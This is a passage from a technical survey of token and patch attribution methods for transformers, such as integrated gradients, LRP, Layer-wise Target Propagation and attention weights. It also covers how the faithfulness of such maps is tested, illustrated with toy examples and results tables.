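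A computer has to approximate the integral by a sum over a limited number of points on the line. If we divide the line for the dog image into ten steps and take the gradient at the end of each, the face and the tail get 0.45 each, so the attributions add up to 0.90 instead of 1. With 50 steps they get 0.49 each. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so 50 steps take 50 times as much compute as a plain gradient, but far less than evaluating thousands of masks.

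Second derivatives also get around saturation. At the full dog image both first derivatives are zero, but the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂face∂tail is −1, so f becomes more sensitive to the face as the tail fades. A second-order approximation from the full image to the blank one correctly predicts that f falls by 1, and splitting the mixed term equally gives the face and the tail 1/2 each.

MFABA, another of the nine methods, uses a second-order approximation along a path that moves the input across a classifier's decision boundary. For language models, Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine second-order sensitivity with the influence of tokens on each other across layers and the information lost when a token is masked. They report better faithfulness and closer agreement with human annotations than existing methods, though their evaluation includes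 a benchmark they built.

### Methods designed for convolutional networks

Several of the nine methods come from research on convolutional networks, image models that slide small filters across a picture. The output of each filter is a "channel", a grid that shows where the filter responded. Grad-CAM weights every channel by its average gradient and adds the channels together:

aₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂f/∂zᵢₖ

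φᵢ = max(0, Σₖ aₖzᵢₖ)

where zᵢₖ is the value of channel k at position i. Setting negative sums to zero keeps only the evidence in favour of the class. The cost is one forward and one backward pass.

To use Grad-CAM on a transformer, one can treat each embedding dimension as a channel and each token as a position. Many image transformers classify from a single summary token, so the patch embeddings at the final layer don't affect the class score and their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM therefore has to use an earlier layer in these models. For the alignment target A, it also has to use a layer earlier than the one where A is computed, because at that layer the map only compares the embeddings with t and does not trace anything through the model. Using an earlier layer brings back the problem of mixing between tokens.

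FullGrad writes a network's output as input × gradient plus a similar term for each bias, a constant added within a layer. This sum is exact for piecewise-linear networks. For convolutional networks, FullGrad combines the terms from all layers into one map. Transformers are not piecewise linear, because attention multiplies embeddings together and normalises the results, and Llama's language layers also have no explicit biases for FullGrad to use.

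CALM is even harder to transfer to a pretrained transformer. It trains the classifier with a hidden variable for the location of the evidence, so the attribution map is part of the model's computation. A pretrained transformer has no such variable, and adding one requires training a new component.

MFABA needs a different kind of adaptation because cosine similarity with a concept vector has no decision boundary to cross. Explaining A with MFABA requires choosing a substitute loss and deciding where the path should stop.

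### What a missing token looks like

Masking methods and integrated gradients both need a value for an absent token, and the attributions can depend heavily on that value. If we replace the blank baseline in the dog example with a grey image whose patches all have the value 0.5, f is 0.75 at the baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then give the face and the tail 1/8 each. The ranking is the same, but each patch appears to contribute much less to the concept.

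The choice of baseline can also change an attribution's sign. Suppose a model's output is the brightness of one patch, which is 0.3. The patch contributes +0.3 compared with a black baseline, but −0.2 compared with an average brightness of 0.5. If the patch is black, as in a black hull, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives it exactly zero however the patch affects the model's output, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

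*LIG* (2026) has a similar problem inside attention layers. It uses a token's own embedding as one of the baselines for measuring what that token receives from the others. This makes the token's contribution to itself zero by construction, so the method has to estimate that contribution separately.

In text, the usual baselines are a zero vector, a padding token, a space and a special mask token. *EnsembleSHAP* uses the mask token in some experiments and a space in others. The mask token is well justified if the model was trained to fill in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which learns by predicting masked tokens at every position, so the mask does represent missing information. Ordinary language models, which predict the next word, never learn a meaning for a zero vector or a padding token.

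The same work describes the straight line from the mask to the real token as passing through states that occurred in the model's training. This seems too strong, because training replaces whole tokens with masks. It includes both ends of the line, but not mixtures such as an embedding that is 40% word and 60% mask.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives most of the attribution to the earliest tokens in language models, and that the scores decay roughly exponentially with position. It concludes that the method performs poorly for these models.

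One remedy is to average over many baselines, which makes the map less dependent on one arbitrary choice. *FRInGe* (2026) describes two methods: Expected Gradients, which usually takes its baselines from the data, and Shapley Integrated Gradients, which builds a set of baselines by proportional sampling. The attributions still depend on the mix of baselines. If half of the baseline images show a dog's face and tail and half show neither, the face and the tail in our example get 1/4 each. The attributions shrink because the concept is common in the baselines, although the model and the image have not changed.

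Another approach replaces each hidden token with something likely given the visible ones, which avoids unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that this gives the same Shapley values as ordinary replacement only if the features are independent. If dogs in the data usually appear under open sky, revealing the sky makes a dog more likely in the hidden patches. The sky then gets a positive attribution even though f ignores it. This is a serious drawback for faithfulness, because the map mixes what the model uses with what tends to occur together in the data.

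*FRInGe* also cites a proposal to define "no information" as an input for which the model's predictions are spread as evenly as possible. This suits a classifier with a list of classes, but A is a single number, so it has no such spread.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report choices such as the baseline with the map. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Reporting the baseline would help readers see where some of this disagreement comes from, but it would not remove it. Researchers can also repeat the attribution with a second reasonable baseline and trust only what appears in both maps.

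### Tracing relevance through the layers

Some methods make use of the transformer's structure instead of comparing the input with a baseline. Attention rollout follows the attention weights from layer to layer. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix A, adds the identity matrix I to represent what each token keeps of its own embedding, and multiplies the results:

R = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₁ + I)

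where L is the number of layers. For example, suppose that the hull patch puts 0.4 of its attention on the water in one layer, and that the summary token puts 0.5 of its attention on the hull in the next. This route adds ½ × 0.5 × ½ × 0.4 = 0.05 to the water's score for the summary token.

Rollout takes only one forward pass, but it gives the same map for "boat", "water" and every other concept, so it cannot localise any one of them. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) makes the attribution depend on the target concept by multiplying the attention weights by their positive gradients, then computes Shapley values from the products. This takes less compute than ordinary SHAP because the model does not have to run again for each set of tokens. The method assumes that attention carries most of the relevant information, and some ways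 of combining the products give Shapley values that are just the products rescaled.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the target and passes it backwards, dividing it among the inputs at each step in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has the value 5 and its inputs supplied 3 and 2, they receive 60% and 40% of its relevance. An earlier form of this method produced the heatmaps that exposed the Fisher-vector classifier's reliance on water. AttnLRP, from 2024, adapts LRP to transformers with rules for components such as attention.

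LRP can attribute the concept in the dog image in one backward pass, but the result depends on how the network computes the concept value. If it computes f = face + tail − face × tail, the three terms are 1, 1 and −1 at the full image. Dividing the −1 equally between the face and the tail leaves each with 1/2. If the network instead computes the same function as 1 − (1 − face)(1 − tail), the product is zero, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and the patches receive none. Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on the function, so they give the same map in both cases.

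Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, send a direction backwards instead of an amount of relevance. A language model has a vector for each word it can produce, and the word's logit is the dot product of this vector with the final embedding. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) saves the activations from one forward pass, then carries the word's vector back through each layer. At the input this gives an "effective target" tᵢ for each token, and the token's attribution is

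φᵢ = xᵢ · tᵢ

where xᵢ is its starting embedding.

To get through an attention head, LTP separates the content that the head moves from the choice of where to take it. The content part treats the attention weights as constants, which makes it linear. The other part estimates how the target would change if the weights shifted. For a token i that attends to token j, this effect is proportional to

αᵢⱼ (vⱼ − v̄ᵢ) · λ

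where vⱼ is the content that token j offers, v̄ᵢ is the weighted average that token i already receives, and λ is the target direction inside the head. A token therefore gets credit for attracting attention only if its content differs from the average in a way that affects the target. By default, LTP gives the two parts equal weight.

Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured the probability of the correct next word when they kept only the top-ranked tokens and when they removed those tokens. The total score in the table is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, so higher is better.

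| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD v2.0 (questions about a passage) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP has the best total on all three datasets, but its advantage over simple averaged attention is small on SQuAD, where the answer depends on one short span. Attention baselines did slightly better at finding the tokens whose removal hurts most on SQuAD and Known 1000. LTP's gain is clearest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Integrated gradients beats the plain gradient on all three datasets, so the claim in *Jacobian Scopes* that integrated gradients performs poorly for language models needs some qualification.

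On SQuAD, LTP took 129 seconds, while activation patching, which replaces internal activations one at a time and reruns the model, took about 5,400.

The faithfulness test also has a weakness, because it removes tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, an input the model never saw in training. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge this and compared LTP with activation patching on a separate task, where the two had a correlation of 0.80. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered attention heads, not input tokens. They also warn that LTP may be less faithful where components interact strongly, since it ignores the cross-terms between them, such as the product of face and tail in our example.

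These experiments all explain the logit of a word. In principle, LTP could also start from a concept vector at a middle layer and produce a map for the concept score, but good results for words would not guarantee that this map was faithful.

### Learned attributors

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network called ExpNet to assign attributions by predicting which words people would mark as the reason for a label. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from the last layer of the text model BERT. Some of the training labels came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but people annotated all the test sets. Trained on two tasks and tested on a third, ExpNet reached F1 scores of 0.398 to 0.473, while the best of 13 other methods on each task scored between 0.350 and 0.396. These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because ExpNet learns what people would highlight.

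Arora and colleagues train directly on the model's behaviour instead. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns to rank components by importance so that the model still gives its original answer when only the top k keep their activations. Training varies k at random, so the same ranking has to work for every k. The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, it mainly ranks internal components and weights, and it learns one ranking for a whole task. The boat can be anywhere in a photograph, so a map of image patches would need separate training for each image.

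## How the faithfulness of a token attribution is tested

Researchers test whether an attribution map is faithful by changing something, usually the input but sometimes the training data or the model's weights, and checking whether the outcome fits the map. They cannot grade faithfulness the way they grade accuracy, because nobody has a list of the tokens that the model really used.

### Insertion and deletion

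The most common tests use only the order in which a map ranks the tokens. Insertion starts from a blank input and reveals the tokens one by one, beginning with the highest-ranked. Deletion starts from the full input and blanks the tokens in the same order. If Tₖ is the set of the k top-ranked tokens out of n, and f is the target, then

Insertion = (1/n) Σₖ ½ [f(only Tₖ₋₁ visible) + f(only Tₖ visible)]

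Deletion = (1/n) Σₖ ½ [f(Tₖ₋₁ blank) + f(Tₖ blank)]

with k running from 1 to n. These are the areas under the two curves by the trapezoid rule. A good map raises the target quickly as tokens appear, which gives a high insertion score, and lowers it quickly as they disappear, which gives a low deletion score. Goldberg and colleagues use both tests, with the alignment A as the target.

In the image of the dog, the concept value is 1 if either the face or the tail is visible, and the sky has no effect.

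| Ranking | Target as patches appear | Insertion | Target as patches disappear | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, tail, sky | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Face, sky, tail | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 |
| Sky, face, tail | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 |

The ranking face-sky-tail puts the sky, which is irrelevant, above the tail, which is half of the evidence. Deletion detects this error because the target stays at 1 until the tail is removed, but insertion doesn't because the face alone already brings the target to 1.

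Insertion can also reveal ranking errors that deletion misses. If the concept value were face × tail, so that the model needed both, the ranking face-tail-sky would score 0.50 on insertion and face-sky-tail only 0.17, while both would score 0.17 on deletion. Researchers therefore need both tests. Some subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, as Jantsch and colleagues did for LTP. For the original concept value, this gives 0.33 for the correct ranking and 0 for face-sky-tail. However, the combined score doesn't show which test a map failed.

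The names of the tests are not standard. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a method for vision transformers by "pixel deletion", but removes the least important pixels first, so a higher area is better. This is insertion run backwards, because the top-ranked pixels stay until last, and it gives the same area if the blank value is the same. The rankings face-tail-sky and face-sky-tail would both get 0.83, so although DAVE has the flattest curves on both transformers, that is little evidence that its maps include redundant parts of an object. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which explains text classifiers, runs the removals in both orders.

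### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For text, researchers often test a selection of words, called a rationale, instead of a full ranking. DeYoung and colleagues included two scores for rationales in ERASER, a benchmark from 2020. If R is the rationale for an input x,

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction collapses without it, and low sufficiency, meaning that the rationale alone preserves the prediction. For the dog image, the face alone has the best possible sufficiency, 0, but the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0. The face and tail together have a perfect sufficiency of 0 and comprehensiveness of 1, but so does the whole image, so the scores mean little without a limit on the size of the rationale.

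To grade a full map, one can remove the top 5% of tokens, then the top 10% and so on, and average the results. The average fall in probability is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Another measure, log-odds, averages the change in the logarithm of the probability, and can give a very different picture of how two methods compare. Suppose one method cuts a probability from 0.90 to 0.09 and another cuts it to 0.009. The falls in probability are 0.81 and 0.891, a difference of 10%, but on the logarithmic scale the second fall is twice the first. *Contrast-CAT* reports an average lead over the runner-up on DistilBERT, a small text model, of 1.31 times by AOPC and 2.39 times by log-odds.

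### Correlation with measured effects

Faithfulness correlation, also known as μFidelity, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. One blanks many random sets of tokens and compares the total attribution of each set with the fall in the target:

corr over sets S of [ Σ φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x without S) ]

In the dog image, blanking both the face and the tail lowers the target by 1, while blanking either of the other two pairs of patches leaves it unchanged. Integrated gradients gives the face, the tail and the third patch scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the totals for the three pairs are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and their correlation with the drops in the target is 1. A map that gives all the credit to the face has totals of 1, 1 and 0, and its correlation is 0.5.

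If each set contains only one patch, the target never falls, so the correlation is undefined. The result can therefore depend heavily on the size of the sets. A correlation also ignores scale. Integrated gradients implies that blanking the face and the sky would lower the target by 1/2. The target would not change, yet the correlation is perfect.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, seven of them variants of the vision transformer. They found that faithfulness correlation did little to distinguish the methods. Their set-up may partly explain this. Each set had 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and there were only 20 sets per image. They acknowledge that their conclusion is specific to these choices. They also took the absolute value of every score before the tests, so a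 patch that counted against the class was treated as evidence for it.

### Randomising the model's weights

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that changes the model instead of the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and measured how similar the new map was to the original. They made the same comparison with a network trained on random labels, which has no real classes to learn. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned. Several popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, whose maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Such a method might highlight the dog's face because that patch has the most edges, regardless of what the model computes.

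The weight-randomisation test is useful only for rejecting methods. A map of fresh random noise passes because it changes completely when the weights change. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can score very well. They also argued that randomising from the output downwards leaves too much in place. Features with strong activations in the lower layers will probably still strongly affect the output, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In a transformer, each layer adds to an embedding instead of replacing it, which probably preserves even more of the input's structure. Moderate similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation is therefore hard to interpret.

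### The objection that masked inputs are unfamiliar

Insertion, deletion, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and faithfulness correlation all run the model on inputs with parts removed or masked. A photograph with grey squares across it, or a review with a third of its words missing, may be unlike anything in the training data. If the target score falls, the model may have lost evidence or may handle unusual inputs badly, and the curve is consistent with both explanations.

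In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of attribution methods by deletion score changed considerably with what replaced the deleted pixels. They tested more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 with 11 fillings, including zeros, random noise and local averages, and they report the same instability for a vision transformer. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look good by choosing the right filling.

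The way a test removes features can change which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model, f = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, which unfamiliar inputs do not confuse. Setting feature i to zero removes wᵢxᵢ from the output, so methods that rank by this product, such as input × gradient and integrated gradients, score better. Adding noise to the feature changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, so methods based on the gradient alone score better. With weights of 3 and 1 and feature values of 1 and 5, the second feature matters more if features are set to zero (5 against 3), and the first matters more if the same noise is added to each (3 against 1). Both rankings are correct for their own test, because the two tests define removing a feature differently.

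Insertion gave much more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues think this is a bad sign. They measured how far each partly filled image was from the nearest training image in the model's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unusually far from the training images, because insertion starts from an entirely artificial image. A map can therefore score well by quickly bringing the image back into the usual range. About 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly close to the training images. They also found that the model often confidently predicted some class from the filling alone, so an image that looks empty to us may not be a neutral input for the model.

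With vision transformers, one can leave a patch out of the sequence instead of painting over it. This avoids having to choose an arbitrary colour, but most models were not trained on photographs with missing patches either.

### Retraining and realistic infilling

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on the damaged inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), blanks the top t% of pixels in every training and test image, trains a new model from scratch, and compares its accuracy with the original's:

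ROAR(t) = accuracy with full images − accuracy after removal and retraining

A large fall in accuracy suggests that the map found pixels that carry information about the class. But this is evidence about the data rather than the model we wanted to explain. For the Fisher-vector classifier, for example, a faithful "boat" map highlights the water. If we blank the water in every image and retrain, the new model can learn to recognise hulls, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The map would then score poorly even though it is faithful to the first model. A new model could also learn from the shape of the blanked region, since a boat-shaped gap is good evidence of a boat. Retraining a large language model for every method and every value of t would also take a very large amount of compute.

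Another approach is to fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model. The result looks natural, but it may restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, but when the test removes it, the generative model fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the picture is snowy. The prediction does not change, so the map appears to be wrong. If the test then removes the dog, the generative model may replace it with snow too, which adds to the evidence for a husky.

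Picard and colleagues find a trade-off among the standard fillings: the more information a filling removes, the less familiar the image becomes. They propose filling with an image optimised for each model so that the input to the model's last layer is zero. This improves the trade-off but does not remove it, and the optimisation may not find the best such image. The method also assumes a classifier's final layer, so it would need some adaptation to work for alignment with a concept vector at a middle layer.

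### Matching how much information remains

Zhao and Shan took a different approach for language models in 2024. Instead of removing the top tokens outright, they treat each attribution score sᵢ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping token i. The model runs on the randomly masked text, and one measures how far its probabilities for the next word have moved, using the Hellinger distance:

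H(P, P′) = (1/√2) × [Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)²]^½

This is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. Let H₀ be the distance when every token's embedding is zero, H_keep the distance when one keeps tokens with probability sᵢ, and H_remove the distance when one keeps them with probability 1 − sᵢ. Then

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency and Soft-NC a version of comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

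Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a map with higher scores keeps more of the text and can do well on Soft-NS for that reason alone. If a map of the dog image gives the face 0.81, the tail 0.36 and the sky 0.09, the expected concept value after random masking is 1 − 0.19 × 0.64 ≈ 0.88. A flat map that gives every patch 0.9 does not distinguish between patches, but it keeps so much of the image that the expected value is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

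Their solution is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a fixed value π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. The informative map already has an average of 0.42. Bringing the flat map down to 0.42 reduces its expected concept value to 1 − 0.58² ≈ 0.66, and the informative map wins, as it should.

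Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods and a random baseline on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three classification and two text-generation datasets. The eight methods include their own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. They varied π from 0.05 to 0.95, drew 15 random masks at each value, and took the area under the curve. Matching clearly affects the results on IMDb film reviews. The middle columns of the table give the original results on Llama, and the last column gives each method's rank out of nine on the two models after matching.

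| Method | Expected words kept | Original Soft-NS | Ranks after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 3 and 5 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 9 and 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 4 and 7 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 5 and 4 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 7 and 6 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 6 and 3 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 1 and 2 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 2 and 1 |

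The original ranking mostly reflected how many words each method kept. Random scores ranked second in the original test but last after matching. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting one token's representation to zero, rose from last into the top two.

The matched results support Grad-ELLM less convincingly. It has the best average on the matched version of Soft-NC for both models, but Huang and Chan used these same scores to choose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model. On one of the models, its lead also depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Scores on BoolQ run from about 1.6 to 2.4, compared with below 1 on every other dataset, and Grad-ELLM would rank fourth without it.

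Matching makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it does not answer the objection about unfamiliar inputs. In Huang and Chan's description, each random draw either keeps a token's embedding whole or sets it to zero, so the model still runs on incomplete text, which they acknowledge may differ from natural text. Matching the number of words also does not match the amount of information, since deleting "terrible" from a film review removes more information than deleting "the". Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5, and Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the maps were poor or the model needed more context to do the task.

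They also repeated the tests with the attention weights frozen at their values for the intact text. This measures the effect of the tokens' content while preventing the model from shifting attention to other words. If the face and tail are redundant because the model attends to the tail when the face is missing, freezing the attention could make the face look more important. Which test to use depends on whether we want to know what the model did with this input or what it could have done without part of it.

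### A definition with valid edits

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, includes this concern in the definition of faithfulness. Its last author is Julius Adebayo, who led the work on weight randomisation. The definition applies to a stated family of edits, such as replacing tokens with a mask, and a stated tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

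- Agreement: |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ for every edit in the family, where Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the attribution scores predict.
- Validity: the edits belong to a family that the model trained on, or that its training explicitly prepared it for.

Agreement is a stricter test than a good ranking or a high correlation because it requires the sizes of the effects to be right. Suppose our dog model was trained with blank patches, so that every edit is valid. We can then compare three maps by adding up the scores of the blanked patches in each. We can leave out the sky, which has no effect and scores zero in every map.

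| Patches blanked | Actual fall | Integrated gradients (1/2, 1/2) | Leave-one-out (0, 0) | Compromise (1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Tail | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Face and tail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Largest error | – | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

If the family of edits includes only single patches, leave-one-out is perfectly faithful and integrated gradients is not. If it includes only the pair, the reverse is true. If it includes all three edits, any map that adds up scores has a largest error ξ of at least 1/3. The scores for the face and the tail can each be at most ξ, so their sum is at most 2ξ. That sum must also be within ξ of 1, so 3ξ is at least 1. Calling a map faithful therefore means very little unless we know the edits and the tolerance.

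The validity condition addresses part of the objection. Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, trained its diffusion language model, Steerling-8B, on masked text, so a fall in the output is more likely to reflect lost evidence than unfamiliar input.

This helps only with models trained in this way. Under the definition, the usual masking tests are not valid for an ordinary language model or image classifier. One could fine-tune such a model on masked inputs, but the explanation would then be of the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

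Even for Steerling-8B, the result of a deletion test can be ambiguous, because a model trained to predict masked words can guess them from the surrounding text. If we mask "dog" in "she put the lead on the dog", the model may infer the word, and the output may hardly change even though the model relied on "dog" when it was visible. The edit is valid, but the test measures what the model can do without the word. Random masks also rarely include the particular combinations that a deletion test produces. With 20 tokens and half of them masked on average, any one pattern turns up about once in a million draws.

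The paper's own input attribution also has a weakness. It uses leave-one-out, which scores each token by masking it alone and measuring the change in the output, so the scores automatically match the effects of masking single tokens. A more demanding test would check whether the scores predict the effect of masking several tokens together.

### Whether the tests agree

If the tests all measured the same property, they should at least rank attribution methods in a similar order. Huang and Chan compared seven methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest language model they tested. Ranked by average score on the matched versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, these eight have a rank correlation of only about 0.29. Integrated gradients is third on sufficiency and last on comprehensiveness. Random scores are last on sufficiency, as they should be, but on comprehensiveness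 they beat integrated gradients, input × gradient and DeepLIFT. Either these three methods are worse than chance at finding everything the model relies on, or the test does not measure this very well.

Insertion and deletion agreed better, with a rank correlation of about 0.63 across nine methods when scores on the 8-billion-parameter Llama are averaged over three classification datasets. Random scores came last on both tests. Even so, Grad-ELLM in its standard form ranked third on deletion and seventh on insertion. Huang and Chan suggest that its scores are spread over many words, so a little noise can change the order of the top few. This explanation is reasonable, and it means that a method can estimate token importance well overall and still rank the top tokens badly.

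Some of the disagreement probably arises because tests favour methods that resemble them. Huang and Chan say that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound for insertion and deletion when the tests track the model's probability, since it directly measures the effect of zeroing a token. This claim is too strong, because Value Zeroing zeroes one token at a time and so, like leave-one-out, misses redundant evidence. But it does have an advantage when the test also zeroes tokens, just as gradient methods do when the test replaces tokens with noise.

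Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated weakly, and the best method by one measure was often the worst by another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, finds that ROAR, insertion, deletion and ROAD (a later relative of ROAR that avoids retraining) usually rank methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperforms leading methods on existing measures. A high score on one of these measures alone is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful.

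Rankings of attribution methods may not carry over between architectures either. Nishankar and colleagues took the ten methods that work on all eight of their classifiers and ranked them by how often the map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between classifiers was 0.35. This test measures localisation accuracy rather than faithfulness, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a method that did well on ResNet-50 will do well on a transformer.

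### What a good score supports

A low deletion score supports the fairly narrow claim that replacing the top-ranked tokens with the chosen filling lowers the chosen target faster than replacing tokens in another order. The test uses only the order of the attribution scores, so it does not show that their sizes are right. It also does not show that the same ranking would work for another target, or that people would agree with the map.

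*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) separately measures how much attribution methods help in practice, and finds that deletion, insertion and μFidelity scores all predict this badly. On ImageNet photographs, none of the methods helped. The maps may still be faithful, since a faithful map of a complicated computation could easily be unhelpful, but a developer cannot use these scores to choose a tool for finding a model's mistakes.

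Published scores are usually averages over hundreds or thousands of inputs, and a method with a good average can still produce a bad map for a particular input. When that one map matters, it makes sense to run deletion on its input with at least two fillings and compare the result with many random orders. In the dog image this would prove little, because two of the six possible orders reach the best score of 0.50. With 256 patches, a map that beats nearly every random order under both fillings is unlikely to have done so by luck. The map could still omit a redundant part of the boat that random orders also tend to delete late, so it helps to blank all the highlighted patches together and check how much of the target remains.

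## Where saliency-style explanations fail in transformers

Faithfulness tests can show that a saliency map is wrong, but rarely why. In transformers, researchers have traced many bad maps to parts of the design such as attention, normalisation and the grid of patches. Models that write out their reasoning add another source of error, because the generated text comes between the input and the answer. Some of these problems have at least partial fixes, but others come from summarising a model with one number per token and would remain in a different architecture.

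### Attention weights read as explanations

Attention weights make a convenient heatmap because the model computes them anyway, but they don't by themselves show which words caused the output. If a model calls a film review negative and puts most of its attention on the word "waste", other words may still have caused the verdict.

Attention weights can mislead as explanations because they don't measure the content they multiply. A weight of 0.6 on a token whose value vector is almost zero adds almost nothing to the output. Different weights can also give the same output. If three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (½, 0, ½) and (0, 1, 0) both give an average of 1, although the middle token gets no attention in the first case and all of it in the second.

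In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights in a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions, with one attention layer to combine the words. They compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

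With the rest of the network fixed, moving the attention in one negative review from "waste" to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the attention weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to their altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The classifier reduces an average IMDb review of 179 tokens to one number, so many weightings unsurprisingly give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

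*Attention is not not Explanation* tested whether models needed learned attention weights by giving every word equal weight. F1 on AG News fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on a task of predicting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries.

In another test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows this model's F1. The "adversarial" weights came from a model they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention.

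| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat the weights the simpler model learned itself on all four tasks, and the adversarial weights did far worse on three of them. This is good evidence that trained attention picks out words that matter for the task, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because the test runs a different model. I think both papers can be right, since attention weights are far from arbitrary but don't reliably show what drove a particular prediction.

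*Order in the Court* (2021) describes two ways to repair attention-based explanations. The first removes the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output, and the second accounts for the length of each token's content vector. In our example, the first would give the same map for (½, 0, ½) and (0, 1, 0). This removes the ambiguity, but the map no longer shows where the model attended. Other methods multiply attention by gradients, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) finds that these generally work better than attention alone.

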